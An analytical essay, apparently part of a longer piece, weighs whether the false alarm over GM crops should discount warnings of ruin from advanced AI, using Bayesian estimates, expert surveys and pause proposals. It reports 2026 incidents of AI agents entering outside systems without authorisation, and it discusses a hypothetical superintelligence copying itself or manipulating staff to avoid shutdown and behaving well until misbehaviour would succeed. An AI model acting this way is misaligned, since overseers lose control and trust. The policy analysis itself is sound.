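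When precaution would sacrifice little, as with mirror bacteria, a government can act on a warning of ruin while scientists examine each step of the argument. When the precaution itself may cause deaths, as it may have done with Golden Rice, the government has reason to demand a specific mechanism for the catastrophe first. The 2014 argument against GM crops lacked one, and critics could see that without 30 years of harvests.

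## Does the GM record count against ruin arguments about AI?

People who want to stop or slow the development of advanced AI often reason as the 2014 paper did. They mainly fear superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023), in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, appeal to the precautionary principle and want AI companies to prove that their products are safe. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell also compared the race between AI companies to Russian roulette. If the alarm over GM crops was false, critics can fairly ask why the alarm over AI should be different.

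### Who has made the comparison

Several critics of precaution have written about both technologies. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, cites Golden Rice in *How Much Precaution Is Wise?* (Technology Liberation Front, 2019) as a case where precautionary decisions reduced human welfare. His *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022) presents AI policy as a choice between starting from the precautionary principle and starting from a "proactionary" one that favours letting developers go ahead. But he wrote in 2019 that he did not reject all regulation in advance of harm.

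The science writer Matt Ridley similarly complains in *GM Crops Like Golden Rice Will Save the Lives of Hundreds* (2019) that European regulators consider every hazard of a new technology, however implausible, but ignore the hazards of whatever it might replace. His *No need to fear the rise of the machines* (2018) argued that AI would augment people's work rather than replace them. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, calls the precautionary principle an enemy in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), but his main example is nuclear power. Reason, the magazine that published Bailey's attack on Taleb, took the same side on AI in *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*.

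Golden Rice supports these writers on ordinary precaution, because slow approval under ordinary rules probably caused most of the harm. It is weaker evidence about ruin-based precaution, since the regulators who delayed the rice were not trying to prevent human extinction. Forum for the Future's *The continuing benefits of the precautionary principle*, which defends precaution, predicted that companies would keep using the rice as their "poster child" while lobbying the EU for a rival "Innovation Principle". Both principles now have supporters in debates about AI. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that weak versions of the two are compatible, provided regulators count the harm from wrongly blocking a technology as well as from wrongly allowing it.

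Other writers treat GM crops as a lesson in politics. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Genetically Modified Organisms* calls them a "precautionary tale" for AI governance. It opens by describing a largely American technology that promised longer lives and less poverty, which could be either GM crops or AI. A Manila Times column (2026) says the public had high confidence in biotechnology in the early 1990s, but European countries were considering bans by the end of the decade. It warns that distrust of AI could also lead to restrictive laws.

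In *Go Mobilize*, Harrison (2023) studied the same history to help advocates of an AI pause, asking whether protests like those against GM crops could bring one about. Harrison remarks in passing that concerns about AI safety appear more legitimate than concerns about GM crops. Someone who doubts the concerns about GM crops can therefore still take those about AI seriously.

In their 2014 paper, Taleb and colleagues need only a small probability of ruin for their argument, because they treat the harm as infinite. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares, is quoted in the magazine Skeptic as claiming that if anyone builds superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everybody dies. If he is right, the case for stopping doesn't depend on infinite stakes. But a claim that disaster is likely needs more evidence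 than a claim that it is possible, and a history of false alarms weakens it more.

Read and Taleb, who co-wrote the 2014 paper, have not simply applied its argument to superintelligence. In *What is to be done?*, Read strongly doubts that people will ever create a superintelligence, but he thinks "stupid AI" could still destroy humanity or greatly diminish it, for example by making accidental nuclear war or financial collapse more likely. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?* reports a warning Taleb gave in February 2026, when he considered the rally in AI stocks fragile and expected that software companies might go bankrupt. Economies recover from bankruptcies, so this warning doesn't show whether he thinks AI could cause ruin.

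### How much a false alarm discounts the next warning

Drawing conclusions about AI from GM crops is an example of what forecasters call the outside view, which means judging a case by how similar cases turned out. Bayes's theorem shows how strong the inference is.

Suppose someone gives a new technology a 5 per cent chance of threatening ruin before hearing what anybody else thinks. If the danger is real, experts will warn about it 90 per cent of the time. If it is not, they will warn anyway 10 per cent of the time. After a warning, the probability that the danger is real is

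(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

Now suppose GM crops and similar cases persuade this person that half of harmless technologies attract such warnings. Replacing 0.1 with 0.5 reduces the result to about 9 per cent. A poor record of past warnings can therefore remove most of a new warning's value as evidence.

The GM record can't lower the probability of danger by more than the warning raised it. If experts warned about harmless technologies as often as about dangerous ones, a warning would carry no information and the probability would return to 5 per cent, not to zero. Independent evidence would still count in full, such as the experimental result added in the last column of the table, which is six times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not.

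| How often experts warn about a harmless technology | Probability of danger after the warning | Probability after the warning and the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 74% |
| 50% | 9% | 36% |
| 90% | 5% | 24% |

So a critic who has discredited the warning still has to examine the experiment, but must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If researchers are warning about AI because of that experiment, the warning and the experiment are not independent, and the figures in the last column are too high.

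GM crops alone also can't justify moving from the first row to the second. The rate in the first column is the share of harmless technologies that attract a warning of ruin, not the share of warnings that prove false. Suppose the original 10 per cent came from one false alarm among ten harmless technologies. Adding GM crops makes it two out of eleven, or 18 per cent, and the probability after a warning falls from 32 to 21 per cent. It would take eight such additions in a row to reach 50 per cent. Most harmless inventions, such as contact lenses and LED lamps, have never led anyone to predict human extinction, and a fair count would include them.

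The assumption that experts warn about 90 per cent of real dangers is a guess, because nobody can collect cases in which a warning of human extinction came true. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies* makes the related point that people may not yet have seen the effects of the most important risks from innovation, and it names AI among the technologies that could produce such risks.

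A discounted probability may still be large enough to act on. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This rule applies to finite harms too. If the probability of ruin is 9 per cent, a precaution that removed the danger would be worthwhile if ruin were more than about twelve times as bad as the precaution. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* puts the "risk of ruin" from AI at about 1 per cent and worries about the effects of restrictive AI regimes. But a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so the reader's estimate would justify fairly demanding precautions if they worked.

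People sometimes avoid giving such numbers by saying that the future of AI is too uncertain to estimate. In the discussion under *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk, AI*, a reply to an economist who stressed this kind of uncertainty, one participant observes that it should make optimists more pessimistic and extreme pessimists, such as Yudkowsky, more optimistic. This also answers the 2014 paper's claim that more uncertainty always calls for more caution. More uncertainty calls for more caution if we start out thinking that ruin is nearly impossible, but not if we start out thinking that it is nearly certain.

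### Does AI fit the 2014 criteria better than GM crops do?

Taleb and colleagues would first ask whether the harm could spread through a whole system. The table compares GM crops and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) on the features that worried them. A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned, and anyone who has them can run a copy.

| Criterion | GM crops | Frontier AI |
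|---|---|---|
| Spread | Inserted genes persist in some wild plants but have not spread without limit | People can copy weights at almost no cost. **Contested:** whether an AI could keep copying itself against their wishes |
| Recall | Farmers can largely remove maize or rice, but bentgrass has persisted | A company can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot retrieve weights it has published. **Contested:** whether anyone could switch off a superintelligence |
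| Connectedness | Climate, soil and species limit spread, though trade connects food supplies | The internet connects banks, hospitals and power companies across borders |
| Uniformity | Many varieties share a few inserted genes. **Contested:** whether this makes them fail together | Many organisations depend on a few models and cloud providers |
| Speed of change | Years to breed and approve a crop. **Contested:** whether engineering makes riskier jumps than breeding | Months between models. **Contested:** whether AI will greatly speed up its own development |
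| Stated path to ruin | No specific one | Several, including loss of control and engineered pandemics. **Contested:** whether the necessary steps are possible |

AI meets two of these criteria, connectedness and uniformity, even without assuming superintelligence. DebateUS quotes International Monetary Fund staff, who warned in May 2026 that a single weakness can do more damage when many institutions rely on the same few AI models or software platforms. Schneier, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, worries about "class breaks", security flaws that let an attacker defeat every system of the same kind at once. The closest agricultural parallel is the maize blight of 1970, which also resulted from a shared weakness. Taleb and colleagues recommend spreading risk evenly across many unrelated sources, whereas an economy that runs on a handful of models concentrates it. But the IMF staff are describing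 a financial shock, which a society can recover from.

The 2014 paper's argument about speed can support either side. The Bulwark compares rapid progress in AI with a shock to an ecosystem, which has less chance to adjust when change comes quickly. Taleb and colleagues likewise say that selection works only if new variations arrive slowly enough. But they also praise the internet, Wikipedia and iPhone apps as systems that people improved through small changes tested in real use. An AI company that releases slightly better models every few months, and corrects faults as users find them, could say it works the same way. An opponent could answer that each new model comes from a single huge training run and reaches millions of users almost at once, which is closer to the paper's picture of GM seed.

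The dispute over whether AI can be recalled mostly concerns systems that nobody has built. People who fear superintelligence accept that companies can switch off today's chatbots, but they expect a much more capable system to foresee the attempt and prevent it by copying itself elsewhere or manipulating the staff. Sceptics reply that any AI would still depend on chips, electricity and human labour, all of which people control. Thirty years of planting GM maize can't settle this disagreement, because crops can't foresee a recall or plan to prevent it.

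The greatest difference is that writers on AI have described many routes to catastrophe, while the ruin argument against GM crops lacked a stated one. Philosophers now argue about which kinds of route to include. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, thinks many people in the debate have too narrow a picture of how AI could cause catastrophe. She draws on Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who distinguishes one decisive catastrophe from smaller disruptions that add up until society can't recover.

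A detailed path to catastrophe can still be unlikely. If it requires five steps, each with an even chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has only about a 3 per cent chance. But critics can examine the steps one at a time and say which they doubt, as biologists did with the claim about *Klebsiella*.

### What experts think about each danger

Scientists also view the two dangers differently. In 2015 the Pew Research Center reported that 88 per cent of the American Association for the Advancement of Science members it had surveyed thought GM food was generally safe to eat, compared with 37 per cent of American adults.

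In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences about the long-term effects of advanced AI. The median estimate was a 5 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or higher.

These surveys asked about different things, since food can be safe to eat even if the crop damages wild plants. The scientists Pew questioned came from every field, not just plant biology. They also had nearly twenty years of harvests to judge by, whereas the AI researchers were predicting the effects of something that did not exist. A fairer comparison for the AI survey is what biologists thought before large-scale planting. No equivalent poll was taken then, but in 1987 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found no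 evidence that moving genes between unrelated organisms created unique hazards. Leading biologists had therefore rejected the idea of a special danger before the crops were widely planted, which AI researchers as a group have not done for AI.

The AI figures are still weak evidence about the true risk. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted replied, and being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on civilisation. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an outstanding record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38 per cent. Both exercises predate the AI agents of the past two years, so respondents might give higher or lower figures now.

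The public is less enthusiastic than experts about both GM crops and AI. *Artificial Debates* cites a Pew study in which 47 per cent of AI experts but only 11 per cent of the public were more excited than concerned about AI. An expert can be excited about AI and still think it has a 5 per cent chance of ending in disaster, as many respondents to the AI Impacts survey evidently did, so a critic can't conclude from this gap alone that AI repeats the old pattern of a nervous public and calm scientists.

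Endorsements of AI warnings can also be weaker than they look. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Schneier signed it, but explained that he did not think AI threatened human extinction and saw AI as a serious risk like pandemics and nuclear war. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that extreme future risks should not dominate the debate, but still recommends applying the precautionary principle to AI. Its version calls for institutions that can reduce existing harms and respond to new ones as people learn more, which is ordinary precaution.

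### Are there precursors of ruin from AI?

The best evidence against ruin from GM crops is that thirty seasons have passed without precursor events. This evidence doesn't transfer to AI, which has to build its own record. Schneier expects that record to be informative. He thinks people will see new security risks coming well in advance, and he quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who predicts that merely annoying machines will come long before malevolent ones.

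Several times in 2026, AI agents that companies were testing or training got into outside computer systems without permission. People who fear loss of control can cite these incidents as small-scale examples of the danger they predicted, because the agents did things their developers had not authorised. Those who don't share that fear can point out that people found and stopped the intrusions, that ordinary hackers do similar damage, and that a badly secured test can go wrong even if AI poses no threat to humanity.

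Both descriptions may be accurate, so how much the incidents count as evidence depends on how much more likely they are if AI threatens ruin than if it doesn't. Suppose incidents like these had a 90 per cent chance of happening by now if the danger is real and a 60 per cent chance if it isn't. The person who started at 5 per cent would then raise their estimate only to about 7 per cent. If the chance without the danger was 30 per cent, the estimate would rise to about 14 per cent. Nobody knows the right figures, but most software has security failures, which suggests that the incidents were fairly likely either way.

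Later incidents would be stronger evidence of danger if agents kept operating after their developers tried to stop them, or if each failure spread further than the last despite better security. If failures became rarer as developers learned to contain them, AI would look more like an ordinary hazardous technology. A lack of serious incidents would still be less reassuring than it was for GM crops, because a capable AI, unlike a plant, might behave well until misbehaving would succeed.

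### Who pays for caution?

The people who lost most from precaution against GM crops had little say in it. European voters who disliked GM food gave up almost nothing, while farmers and perhaps children in much poorer countries missed out on the benefits. A long pause in AI could have a similar effect. If advanced AI would speed up medical research, the delay would harm patients, most of them outside the countries that imposed it.

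Alternatives can replace some of the benefits lost by restricting a technology. Taleb and colleagues reply to the case for Golden Rice partly by pointing out that people can add vitamins to food. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a similar argument about AI on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), saying that he likes technology and science and objects only to building general superintelligence. Harrison adds that a limit on training new models would not take away the ones people already use. But the Golden Rice debate shows that an alternative has to reach the people who need it, and nobody knows how many of a superintelligence's possible benefits narrower systems could deliver.

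Even a large sacrifice might be worthwhile if it removed enough of the risk. Suppose a ten-year delay would forgo medical advances that would save a million lives a year, or ten million in total. If we count only people now alive, the delay is justified if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than one in 800. For someone who thinks the chance is 5 per cent, the delay would have to remove more than a fortieth of the risk. The sacrifice with Golden Rice was far smaller, but blocking one crop removed almost none of the supposed danger.

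Too little precaution can also harm third parties. If a company's AI caused a global catastrophe, nearly all the victims would be people who had never agreed to the risk. Supporters of GM crops can fairly say that precaution harmed outsiders for the sake of a danger nobody had demonstrated, but supporters of fast AI development can make the same argument only after showing that the danger is negligible, which the two sides dispute.

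### Bans that stop at the border

Europe's restrictions did not stop Brazil from planting GM soybeans, so they could hardly have prevented a global catastrophe had one been coming. A national ban on AI might do even less. Harrison notes that GM crops had little geopolitical importance, whereas governments increasingly describe AI as an arms race. A country that stops alone may let a rival take the lead, and that rival may be less careful.

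In another way, though, AI is easier to restrict. A farmer can save GM seed and plant it again, but a company that wants to train a frontier model needs many advanced chips, and only a few firms make them. Harrison therefore thinks the United States could impose a temporary pause on its own through its control of hardware, although a lasting one might need an international agreement. The argument is weaker for models that already exist, because running a copy takes far less computing power than training one.

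Local bans on using AI work poorly. After Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, downloads of software that hides a user's location rose by 400 per cent, according to Harrison. If California restricted the training of frontier models, companies could move to Texas. The European campaign against GM crops had an advantage because the major supermarkets had dropped GM ingredients by spring 1999, and that June a few governments were able to block new approvals for the whole EU.

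### What protest achieved in Europe

Harrison thinks the campaign against GM crops is useful to AI protesters partly because it succeeded without a disaster to point to. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. The study attributes this rise to campaigners, hostile newspapers and a series of "trigger events": the BSE crisis, the first shipments of GM soybeans and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Neither BSE nor Dolly was evidence that GM crops were dangerous. Public fear of AI could also surge for reasons that have little to do with the danger, and fade while the danger remained.

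Campaigners may also win rules that don't address what they fear. Harrison advises AI protesters to stress injustice, because abstract arguments about risk don't motivate people, and to ally with artists who object to companies training models on their work. That may be sound political advice, but Europe's campaigners against GM crops got labels, tracing rules and national opt-outs, none of which would have prevented global ruin. An AI movement that campaigns on copyright may similarly get a law that might make training more expensive but wouldn't require anyone to test whether a model was safe.

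Some of the protests also prevented research that could have tested the fears. Activists destroyed experimental plots, and extra security for one British wheat trial cost £180,000. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, a decline Harrison attributes partly to the attacks. Halting research on how models behave as part of an AI pause would be the same mistake.

Restrictions on GM crops tended to outlast the reasons people gave for them. Kenya, for example, kept its import ban for years after the journal had retracted Séralini's study. Governments might instead lift an AI pause before anyone had solved the problem that justified it, because users and investors would press for it to end. European shoppers saw little benefit in GM maize, and few missed it. By 2023, in contrast, over a quarter of the public used AI every day, according to Harrison, and the technology companies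 investing in it were worth trillions of dollars, compared with about $25 billion for Monsanto in the 1990s.

### When should a pause end?

The 1974 pause worked well partly because it had a clear way to end. Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023) compares the letter that began it with the recent letter calling for a pause in AI. Opponents of GM crops often set no condition for lifting the restrictions. Prospect's *Over-precautionary tales* describes campaigners who opposed even field trials, arguing that a trial that found no harm could still have missed something unforeseen.

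Recent proposals about AI differ in how they would end:

| Proposal | When the restriction would end |
|---|---|
| Open letter of October 2025 | When superintelligence is reliably safe and controllable and the public accepts it |
| Lord Hunt, early 2026 | When scientists agree that it can be built safely, with strong public support |
| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | The group would delay superintelligence until 2040 |
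| Yampolskiy, September 2026 | Never |

AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reports that more than 700 people signed the open letter, including the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt asks Britain to lead a similar international effort. Both proposals name conditions that could in principle be met, but the GM record suggests that two of them, scientific consensus and public acceptance, are badly chosen. Philippine judges found no scientific consensus on GM crops eight years after the National Academies' review, so a persistent minority may be able to keep a pause in force indefinitely. If Europe had required public acceptance before approving GM crops, the moratorium might never have ended, whatever the evidence. A test that a developer could pass or fail would be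 easier to apply, although it would be harder to write.

A date avoids these problems. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, accepts that people can't prevent superintelligence forever and wants to use the delay to prepare. The preparation matters because, in the economists' model of GM approvals, waiting has value only if it is likely to produce an answer. If researchers made no progress on controlling AI by 2040, the world would face the same danger and would have given up years of benefits. Reaching the date would then be a reason to review the evidence but not to go ahead.

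Yampolskiy rejects any temporary pause. He argues in The Great Simplification that controlling superintelligence would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never made a mistake, however advanced AI became or whoever attacked it. This is the 2014 paper's argument that small risks add up, and it has the same weakness, because people may learn to reduce the risk fast enough. Yampolskiy thinks they can't. He argues that complex software always fails eventually and that nobody can reliably control something smarter than all of humanity. Researchers can debate these claims about AI with evidence, so his position isn't as closed to argument as Greenpeace's was. But if legislators made the ban permanent, they would need a way to reconsider it if he proved wrong.

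The fear of superintelligence will be harder to test than the fears of 1974 were. Biologists could feed a weakened bacterium to volunteers, and a field trial of maize exposed only one district. Testing a superintelligence might itself cause the disaster. Researchers would have to rely on experiments with weaker systems, and a condition for ending a pause would have to specify how much those experiments can show about stronger systems.
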